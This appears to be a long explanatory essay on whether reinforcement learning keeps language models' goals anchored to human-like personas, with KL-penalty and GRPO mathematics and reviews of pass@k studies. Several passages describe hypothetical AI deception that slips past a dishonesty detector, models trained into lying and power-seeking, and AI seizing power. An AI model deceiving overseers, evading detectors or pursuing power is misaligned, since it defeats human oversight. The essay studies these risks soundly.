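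The experiment measured favorite words rather than goals, and both families learned mainly from text by people. Still, it shows that models "trained on human text" can have a range of starting points, and that human judgments don't quickly erase the differences. When a program checks the answer, as in R1-Zero's training, this second route disappears, because a test suite's scores don't reflect a preference for love or freedom. The route returns whenever the verifier is a language model.

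### Is anyone behind the character?

If the Assistant is a character, something else might be controlling it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. They use "agency" to mean roughly that a system has preferences about the future and acts on its predictions to satisfy them.

One extreme view pictures the network as a "shoggoth", a tentacled alien from a popular internet drawing, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the network has its own goals, possibly inscrutable ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. The opposite extreme is that the network is like an operating system running a simulation. It has no preferences about what the Assistant does, and all the goals belong to the simulated characters.

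The router view lies between them. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged, and the network contains three characters: a tutor who wants to explain things, a comedian who wants laughs and a friend who wants to hear about the user's day. Training might add a simple rule for choosing among them:

1. Keep several characters available.
2. Estimate continually how likely it is that the user is getting bored.
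3. When the estimate passes some threshold, switch to another character.

Suppose a system switches to a joking character when a user tires of algebra, and to a sympathetic listener when the user tires of jokes. None of these characters is trying to prolong the conversation. The system as a whole still has engagement as a goal, because it keeps steering toward it as users and circumstances change. Outcome rewards could easily produce this switching rule if they favor longer conversations, regardless of which characters the system uses.

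A router could also produce deception without any character lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might learn to switch whenever the Olympics come up to Bob, who would be telling the truth. A detector that looks for signs of a dishonest character could miss the switch.

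Routers would add to the accidental spread of goals, but within limits. Marks and colleagues picture the selection rule as crude compared with the characters, so its goal should be easy to guess from the training setup and may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. One of the characters also still produces the output at every moment. These limits depend on the rule staying simple, because a router that planned further ahead and had a better model of its users would begin to look like a shoggoth.

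Current models show little sign of a strong shoggoth, a network with its own goals. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would. We might expect such a network to pursue its goals outside conversations too. But Marks and colleagues don't think their observations strongly favor any of these views, and a shoggoth with reason to hide could also continue a file.

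### Why personas might explain everything, and why they might stop

Reinforcement learning can create agency without any human character, as it did in networks that learned chess and Go from random starting weights. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect something different in language models. One is that post-training may mostly draw out what the base model could already do. If so, most of the machinery for pursuing goals must come from pretraining, where the model learned it as part of simulating characters. They call this question poorly understood and cite evidence on both sides. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities from scratch. This reason weakens as post-training grows, because more training has more opportunity to build something new.

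Their other reason is that reusing characters is easy. A base model has already learned to simulate agents with many different aims in many situations, and developers mostly train for behavior that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show in a conversation. Adapting that ability should be easier than building a second one, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. More reinforcement learning weakens this reason only if the tasks stop suiting human-like characters. As examples of such tasks, Marks and colleagues suggest training on genomic data or industrial sensors, or having one system run hundreds of scattered factories. But each generation of AI leaves behind text about AI assistants, which gives the next one a character to reuse for tasks no person does.

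Their informal impression that the theory held up during 2025 predates the reinforcement learning of 2026. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, goes further and says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. If that is right, human-likeness is the default result of training and also limits what developers can produce on purpose.

The forum essay *How does reinforcement learning affect models* disputes the idea that training only selects among existing characters. It points out that under enough reinforcement learning, models' written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful, which would be odd if selection were the only effect. R1-Zero's mixture of languages fits this description. But strange reasoning is primarily a new strategy for reaching answers, and the model could be using it to pursue the same goals as before.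 Marks and colleagues add that models may not treat their reasoning as something the Assistant says, in which case its style reveals little about the Assistant.

*A Case for Model Persona Research* raises a more direct threat to this anchor. Some tendencies may be so useful for almost any task that enough optimization always produces them, whichever character training started with. The usual example is seeking resources. Such pressure would weaken the anchor, but it could also narrow the range of goals that training produces by accident, because it would push models toward the same few tendencies.

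### Forecasts that the anchor will fail

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes the anchor failing gradually. In the scenario, pretraining teaches a model to simulate different authors, and alignment training fixes it on one identity, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Heavy training on long tasks then distorts that identity. The model comes to count convenient phrasing as honest, and it starts to accept lying when a task requires it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, posted this passage in a comment on Marks and colleagues' essay.

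Training also turns means into ends. At first the model gathers information and resources because it has reasoned that they will help it be a good assistant. That reasoning uses computation and sometimes interferes, so training gradually removes it and leaves the habit of gathering them. A later model has drives such as writing code that works, satisfying curiosity and gaining power.

Kokotajlo thinks the main difference between this account and persona selection is that here reinforcement learning distorts the existing character, whereas in persona selection it makes the model switch to another. Switching can only lead to characters that pretraining supplied, while repeated distortion could give the Assistant goals unlike those of any character in the text. Still, *AI 2027* is a story about how training might go. Most of the drives it names are also familiar in people, so even its most distorted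 model differs mainly in the balance among known motives.

Byrnes's prediction that human influence would be diluted away applies only to long training without new human input. Current training methods don't meet that condition, since developers start again from new base models and include character training. His forecast and the one by Marks and colleagues could therefore both be right, but for different systems.

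Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), doubt that pretraining on human text strongly anchors a model's goals. They argue that learning to predict friendly people needn't make a system friendly, just as learning to imitate drunks doesn't make an actor drunk. Training selects for behavior, and they expect many strange drives to produce the same good behavior in training but lead to different behavior once an AI has the power to act on its strongest drives. The experiments above count somewhat against the actor comparison, because changing how the training text portrayed AI changed models' choices when they were addressed as AI. However, those models were weak and had nothing to gain, while Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about capable ones.

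Carlsmith's essay *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* (2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares by questioning how much safety depends on human-like motives. He grants that AI motives may be alien in important ways, but argues that an AI can be safe without fully sharing human values if it follows instructions safely and turns down chances to seize power in the situations it actually faces. Motives quite unlike a person's could be enough for that. Human-like motives can also be dangerous. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior in persona-like systems to come from recognizable traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Carlsmith's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is over whether good conduct in training will extend to the first situations in which an AI could successfully take power. Developers can't safely rehearse those situations, and the less human an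 AI's motives are, the less human experience helps predict how it will act in them.

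## The mathematics of moving away from the starting model

Byrnes expects long training on outcomes to dilute what a model learned from human text, while Marks and colleagues expect it mostly to select among characters the model learned from that text. Both predictions depend on how far rewards can move a model from its starting point, which can be calculated exactly for an idealized form of training.

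### Reward minus a penalty for change

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training. For a given task, each assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. In RLHF, developers typically maximize the average reward $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

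The quantity on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model more strongly favors responses that the starting model rarely gave. The number $\beta$ is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

To find the best $\pi$, put both terms under one average:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

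The values in the denominator need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. In the ideal solution, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. The result comes from older work that treats control as a kind of inference, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of the proof.

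*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the solution as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. This has the same form as the persona theory's rule for updating on characters, with responses in their place. A large $\beta$ makes the evidence weak, so the model changes little. With no penalty, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response or responses, even if the reward were perfect. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account is preliminary and doesn't yet explain, for example, why reward in one set of RLHF experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence.

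Suppose a behavior earns one unit more reward than every alternative. Its odds against the alternatives then grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Growth in odds | Final share, starting at one in a million | Final share, starting at one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.000002% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | over 99.99% | 6.7% |
| 0.03 | 300 trillion | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

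Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the one-in-a-million behavior from rare to nearly universal. A model that always behaved this way would have a divergence of $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 13.8. The penalty is $\beta$ times this divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 1.38, which is more than the one unit of reward the behavior gains, but at $\beta = 0.05$ it is only 0.69. The penalty equals the reward at about $\beta = 0.072$.

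A behavior that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, just as a character with a prior of zero does. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so exact zeros come mainly from how developers sample. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), for instance, describes cutting off the least likely tokens while the model generates its training attempts.

### How GRPO approximates this

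DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train R1-Zero. One round goes as follows:

1. Save a copy of the current model and have it write $G$ attempts at a question.
2. Score each attempt against the rest of its group, as in R1-Zero's training. The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's advantage.
3. For each token in an attempt, compute the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the saved copy. Adjust the weights to raise $\rho$ where the advantage is positive and lower it where the advantage is negative.
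4. Give no credit for pushing $\rho$ above $1+\varepsilon$ or below $1-\varepsilon$. This is called clipping, and it keeps any one update small.
5. Subtract $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model, then start again with new attempts.

Leaving out the average over tokens, the objective is

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\!\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

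Rare successes get extra weight. If one attempt in 16 passes, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure's is −0.26, but if eight pass, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces everything in a passing attempt, including detours and stated motives that did nothing to help it pass. Over many attempts, the effects of these incidental features tend to cancel out, unless the features correlate with passing.

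Clipping slows the growth of rare behavior. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that with the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update, while one that starts at 0.9 has no effective limit. A one-in-a-million token would need about 72 increases of 20% to reach a probability of one half. *DAPO* raises $\varepsilon$ for increases to 0.28 to leave more room for unlikely tokens. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, which allows an elevenfold increase.

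The penalty is also weaker in practice than the formula suggests. DeepSeek used $\beta = 0.04$ in 2024, but 0.001 for R1-Zero, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so after the first replacement the penalty measured distance from a model that had already moved. If training reached the ideal solution before each replacement, the growth factors would multiply, and two stretches at $\beta = 0.1$ would have the same effect as one at $\beta = 0.05$. Replacing the reference once would then raise the behavior in the example from 2.2% to 99.8%.

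The exponential formula doesn't exactly predict where GRPO converges. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) showed that, without clipping, GRPO's penalty behaves like a divergence measured in the opposite direction, and that dividing by the standard deviation changes the effective reward. The solution still multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that rises with its advantage, so a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. They also found that at a typical $\beta$ of 0.04, the reward may largely outweigh the reference model.

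### What changes without the penalty

Several developers have since removed the penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) adds that the penalty suits RLHF because the reward model learned from the starting model's responses and may misjudge very different ones. A fixed rule for checking answers doesn't have that problem. *MiMo* (2025) also drops the penalty, and *Olmo 3* (2025) calls doing so common practice and reports no instability or over-optimization. But DeepSeek adjusts the penalty by subject, finding that mathematics can do better with little or none, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) still includes a KL term.

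Suppose a task has two approaches that always pass, and the starting model uses the first nine times as often as the second. With even a tiny penalty, the ideal solution discards the failing responses and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions, so the ratio stays at nine to one. With no penalty, any mix of the two approaches earns the same reward, even if one disappears. The mix a run ends up with then depends on where it started, which attempts it happened to sample and how the algorithm updates the weights. If the two approaches reflect different motives, dropping the penalty could therefore increase the accidental spread in motives across runs.

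How much more is unclear. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at the same divergence from the starting model. They matter more in long runs. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles both images and text learned visual mathematics faster without the penalty, but its scores later fell. The model with the penalty kept improving and did better on general benchmarks. The researchers attribute the decline to forgetting. This is evidence that the model's abilities weakened, but a model may forget facts and skills without losing its human-like motives, or the reverse.

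Some penalties don't tie a model to human data. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes small models, trained from scratch, that got worse during training when researchers removed a KL penalty. That penalty measured distance from a recent version of the same model and was meant to keep training stable.

### Only attempts that happen can earn reward

The exponential formula describes where training would end if it compared every possible response, but GRPO compares only the responses the model writes. If a behavior has probability $p$, it should appear about $np$ times in $n$ attempts, and the chance that it never appears is about $e^{-np}$.

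In 16 million attempts, about three times as many as R1-Zero made, a one-in-a-million behavior should appear about 16 times, and the chance of missing it is about one in nine million. A one-in-a-trillion behavior has only about one chance in 60,000 of appearing at all. At $\beta = 0.03$ the ideal solution would use the rarer behavior 99.7% of the time, but a real run would almost certainly never find it.

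*ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that when every attempt at a question fails, only the penalty, if there is one, still acts on the weights. The penalty pulls the model back toward the reference. Developers therefore avoid such questions. The *DAPO* and *MiMo* recipes filter out questions that the model always passes or always fails. For one set of synthetic tasks, DeepSeek kept only the 4,417 that its model had solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model solves one time in a million would have about one chance in 10,000 of passing that filter.

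A sequence of easier tasks gets around the limit. Suppose the one-in-a-trillion behavior consists of four steps, and the model takes each step one time in a thousand. If only the full sequence earns reward, the first success takes about a trillion attempts. Suppose instead that the developer begins with a task that needs only the first step. The model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and training can make that step reliable. The next task needs the first two steps, but the model now takes the first almost every time, so its chance of success is again about one in a thousand. Even if each stage took 100,000 attempts, all four would take 400,000.

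DeepSeek automated part of this for DeepSeek-V3.2. A model proposed a simple task with a solution and a program to check the solution, then made the task harder step by step. The approach works only if each stage earns reward by itself. If only the combination of all four steps earns reward, training has no intermediate stages to reinforce.

With a good sequence, developers could lead a model to a disposition it would almost never have shown at the start, which widens the range of goals they can produce on purpose. An ordinary set of tasks could do the same by accident if slightly bolder shortcuts kept getting rewarded as the tasks got harder.

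### The base-model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (March 2026), Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a theorem that makes the sampling limit precise. They study a simplified language model that writes responses of $N$ tokens, choosing each from $k$ options. Training changes only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. They also assume that some setting of the weights would, at every step, score the correct next token higher than every other option by at least a margin $\gamma$.

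If the base model already gives the correct response with probability $\alpha$, training can make it nearly certain with a number of reward checks that grows roughly as $1/\alpha$. To cut the error rate across all prompts to some level $\epsilon$, training also has to fix prompts on which the base model does badly. Rank the prompts by how likely the base model is to answer them correctly, and set aside the worst fraction $\epsilon$. The likelihood at that cutoff is what Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood quantile, $Q(\epsilon)$, and up to logarithmic factors the number of checks needed is

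$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\min\!\left\{\frac{1}{Q(\epsilon)},\; k^N\right\} + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

If the base model is no better than random guessing at the cutoff, the count reaches $k^N$, which is exponential in the response's length. Pushing the error rate well below the base model's can require a count that large. They also proved that, in the worst case, no other algorithm with the same access to the base model and the rewards can do substantially better.

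Rewards for partial progress remove the barrier. If the verifier checks the response after every token, $k^N$ falls to about $N \times k$. In one of their experiments, responses had 128 tokens with 32 options each, so $k^N$ is about $10^{193}$ and $N \times k$ is 4,096. Four of the 32 kinds of prompt started with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of a correct response. The success rate on those four stayed near zero through 4,000 training steps with outcome rewards, but rose when the reward covered each token.

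The theorem is strong evidence that outcome rewards alone can't be relied on to find something the base model almost never does. But it assumes a single correct response, which is very restrictive. A mathematics problem usually has many acceptable solutions, and the chance of finding one is the sum of their probabilities. Networks also change their internal features during training, and practice on easy problems may help with hard ones in ways that a worst-case result doesn't include. Measuring how close real models come to this barrier requires experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities.

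### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail result usually carries even less than the one bit it could. If the model passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1% it is 0.08 bits, and at one in a million it is 0.00002.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares this with pretraining. He estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. An attempt of 10,000 tokens with one pass-or-fail result provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and long frontier tasks in 2025 might take a million tokens. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning can therefore make a model very good at the tasks it practices while adding little general ability.

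He also notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit would raise them, and that some bits matter more than others. It is almost always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but not to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

The last point matters most for goals. Picking one option out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about 10 bits of information, and picking a one-in-a-million option takes about 20. If a base model already represents a million possible goals, a few dozen well-chosen results could in principle single one out. Describing a complicated new goal from scratch would take far more information. A goal that the model already represents may also apply broadly from the start, much as training a model on archaic bird names brought out a 19th-century outlook. But results can select among goals only if some goals lead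 the model to pass more often than others.

### From responses to goals

The exponential formula and the barrier theorem assign probabilities to responses. A goal affects those probabilities only through the responses it leads to on training tasks, so training can produce a goal even when it can't produce a particular behavior. The game agent that learned to collect keys, for example, didn't have to discover any rare behavior, because collecting keys was common and useful throughout its training.

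A small divergence from the starting model also doesn't guarantee that the trained model has the same goals. Developers measure divergence as an average over training prompts. Suppose that one prompt in a million offers a chance to seize some resource, and training raises the model's probability of taking it from one in a million to nearly 100%. The divergence on that prompt is 13.8, but it adds only 0.000014 to the average. Situations that never come up in training add nothing. A large divergence, meanwhile, may reflect only a new style of reasoning, like R1-Zero's mixture of languages.

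Training might produce a goal that didn't influence any early attempt. All of a model's behavior depends on the same weights, so rewarding ordinary attempts also changes how it would act in other situations. Many of these small changes could gradually produce a motive that the base model never had, as in the distortion imagined in *AI 2027*. The sampling limit doesn't rule this out, because each step would reinforce behavior that the model already shows.

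## Does outcome training add anything the base model lacked?

The barrier theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how much real training adds. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure this by letting base models attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times. If the base model occasionally solves a problem that the trained model solves reliably, training has made an existing ability dependable, but if the base model never solves it, training may have added a new one.

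### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

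They then average this over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A large $k$ reveals abilities that ordinary accuracy hides, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

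Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, training raised the share of its training problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in one attempt from 9.9% to 42.5%, but lowered the share it solved within 256 attempts from 67.2% to 64.3%. With many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a trained version of the same model solved 19, while the base model solved those 19 and four more.

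Every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the tests. A later study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training and found that its base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

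Even if outcome training only makes existing abilities reliable, it could still give a model new goals, because whether a model has a goal depends mostly on how reliably it pursues it. A base model can write the part of an assistant that grabs resources, and over enough attempts it presumably will. Training that makes the assistant do so every time adds nothing by the pass@k standard. But it may give the model a goal of acquiring resources, which a model that grabs them once in 10,000 attempts doesn't have.

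The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found also happened within single models. Accidental spread depends on how much finished models differ between training runs, which pass@k doesn't measure.

### Longer training and partial credit

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from Nvidia, trains for longer and periodically resets the reference model. Its developers reported that it extended what a small model could do, especially on puzzles the model had been bad at. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows a model's range and prolonged training widens it, which would reconcile the two findings.

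Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL's models against their starting model in *The Invisible Leash?*, using about 3,400 questions and up to 16,384 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in 10,000 attempts may or may not solve it in a given test. But chance alone wouldn't favor losses so heavily. Most of the benefit was in reliability. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first attempt succeeded 96% of the time for a ProRL model and 12% for the starting model, yet both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. The starting model had already learned from R1's worked solutions, so it may have had less left to gain than a true base model.

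The clearest gain comes from a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, created a new programming language for an old puzzle game about sorting robots. Their starting model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles of one type and never wrote a fully correct program. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

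Sun and colleagues found that a model learned nothing when they rewarded only programs that passed every test. They then gave partial credit for each test passed, and after this warm-up switched to rewarding only complete success. Fewer than 1% of programs passed for about 450 steps, then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. In a separate simulation task, trained models could handle harder problems and new combinations of familiar ones, but did much worse on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

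*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) reports gains on ordinary mathematics. The researchers trained five models in three rounds. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem 256 times, to identify problems at the edge of its ability. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 20 worked solutions to such problems from a teacher model, and ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

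In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable. Since 350 cases were unsolved after training, the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 that they could solve before. That ratio of gains to losses is much better than ProRL's, but the order of the tasks can't explain all of the difference. The teacher's solutions are demonstrations, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve. The ordinary training in the comparison didn't use a teacher's solutions. One starting model, which DeepSeek had built to reason, also solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt. A score that low suggests that the test settings hurt its performance, so part of its improvement may be adjustment to those settings.

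Together, these studies make it hard to defend the strict claim that outcome rewards can never add an ability. Sun and colleagues' model learned a new procedure without seeing any solutions. Its target throughout was a program that passes its tests, so the experiment showed a new strategy but gave no sign of a new goal.

### How rare is too rare?

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for producing the movie quotation comparing life to a box of chocolates. To control the starting point, they first fine-tuned some copies to make the quotation more likely and others to suppress it. The table shows how often models produced the quotation before and after training with a reward only for the exact words.

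| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Made likelier, before | Made likelier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The suppressed copies all started at zero and stayed there. Training went from almost always failing at a starting rate of 0.5% to almost always succeeding at 3.5%, though these models also differ in size. A longer run with more attempts would lower the threshold.

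The result changed again when Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for closeness to the quotation: Qwen3-1.7B produced it nearly half the time. They also trained a model on one AIME problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%, while giving credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The suppressed copy learned some of the steps but still never reached the answer.

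The researchers had to know the solution to give credit for those steps. Developers who wanted to use partial credit to build an unfamiliar disposition would likewise have to describe the steps toward it and check each one. This limits what the result implies about which dispositions developers can produce on purpose.

### Chess models from first game to last reward

Ordinary pretraining data is so large and mixed that researchers can rarely say what a base model learned from it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by training small models only on chess. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they were trained on puzzles with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a perfect solution and 0 after any mistake.

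From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues fitted a formula for the final pass@1 score:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. Every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same amount, $g$, to the score until scores start to level off. Models with lower pretraining loss score higher after the same reinforcement learning, and $g$ is larger for models trained on more human games. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

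Measured by pass@1, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the budget. For models with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32%. The fitted formula gives about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. On pass@16, the larger models gained little or nothing from more reinforcement learning, and extra pretraining often helped more. In chess, at least, human data still determined how much a model could gain from rewards.

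Shen and colleagues also found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked among its top three. On hard puzzles, it more often promoted correct moves that had previously had a probability below 5%. That threshold is too high to call these moves nearly absent, as they do, because a chess position typically has around 30 legal moves, and random choice would give each about 3%.

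On the hard puzzles, training also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favored. Wrong moves never earned reward, so the preference for them presumably carried over from training puzzles where similar moves were right. The game agent that collected useless keys generalized in the same way. In the puzzles this produced a bad habit in choosing moves, but a motive that helped in most training tasks could spread the same way.

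### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with their answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The researchers attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen, for instance, began to reason in code more often.

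Another explanation is that Qwen had memorized the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that they were in its pretraining data, and reports that random rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse. But in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model can't have memorized. They compared two versions of the open model OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Both learned from the same written attempts, with the same random rewards.

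When the attempts came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, and the later version gained 4.5. The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for almost all of its average gain. The other 15 runs gained an average of about 0.4 points. The effect of random rewards therefore depends on chance, and a large gain is more likely when the model is already close to having the ability.

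Random rewards can also make a model worse. Clay and colleagues used them to train OLMo 3 on 100 mathematics prompts, and its score on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%. When they used a broad mixture of prompts, all its abilities collapsed. Qwen improved when trained on the narrow set of prompts because its most common approaches to mathematics were good ones.

A random reward can't point a model toward any particular goal, but it may change which existing tendency dominates. If clipping favors common behavior, a common motive could grow stronger even though it doesn't affect whether the model passes. If the model's usual motives are human-like, that would tie its motives more closely to human data. Chance can also make models diverge, since only one of 16 runs with the same recipe reached 80%. These experiments didn't test whether motives vary between runs as much as arithmetic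 does.

### When the reasoning stops reading like a person's

The wording of a model's reasoning is separate evidence of change. R1-Zero mixed languages because nothing in its reward favored readable reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to the intended language, even though this slightly lowered performance. OpenAI's o3 developed an odd vocabulary. In excerpts that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in 2025, it uses words such as "overshadow" and "vantage" where their ordinary meanings don't fit.

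Changes in wording can themselves improve accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small Qwen model that, after reinforcement learning, consistently opened its solutions with "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per solution, up from 0.3. Training raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, but inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the rest of the gain.

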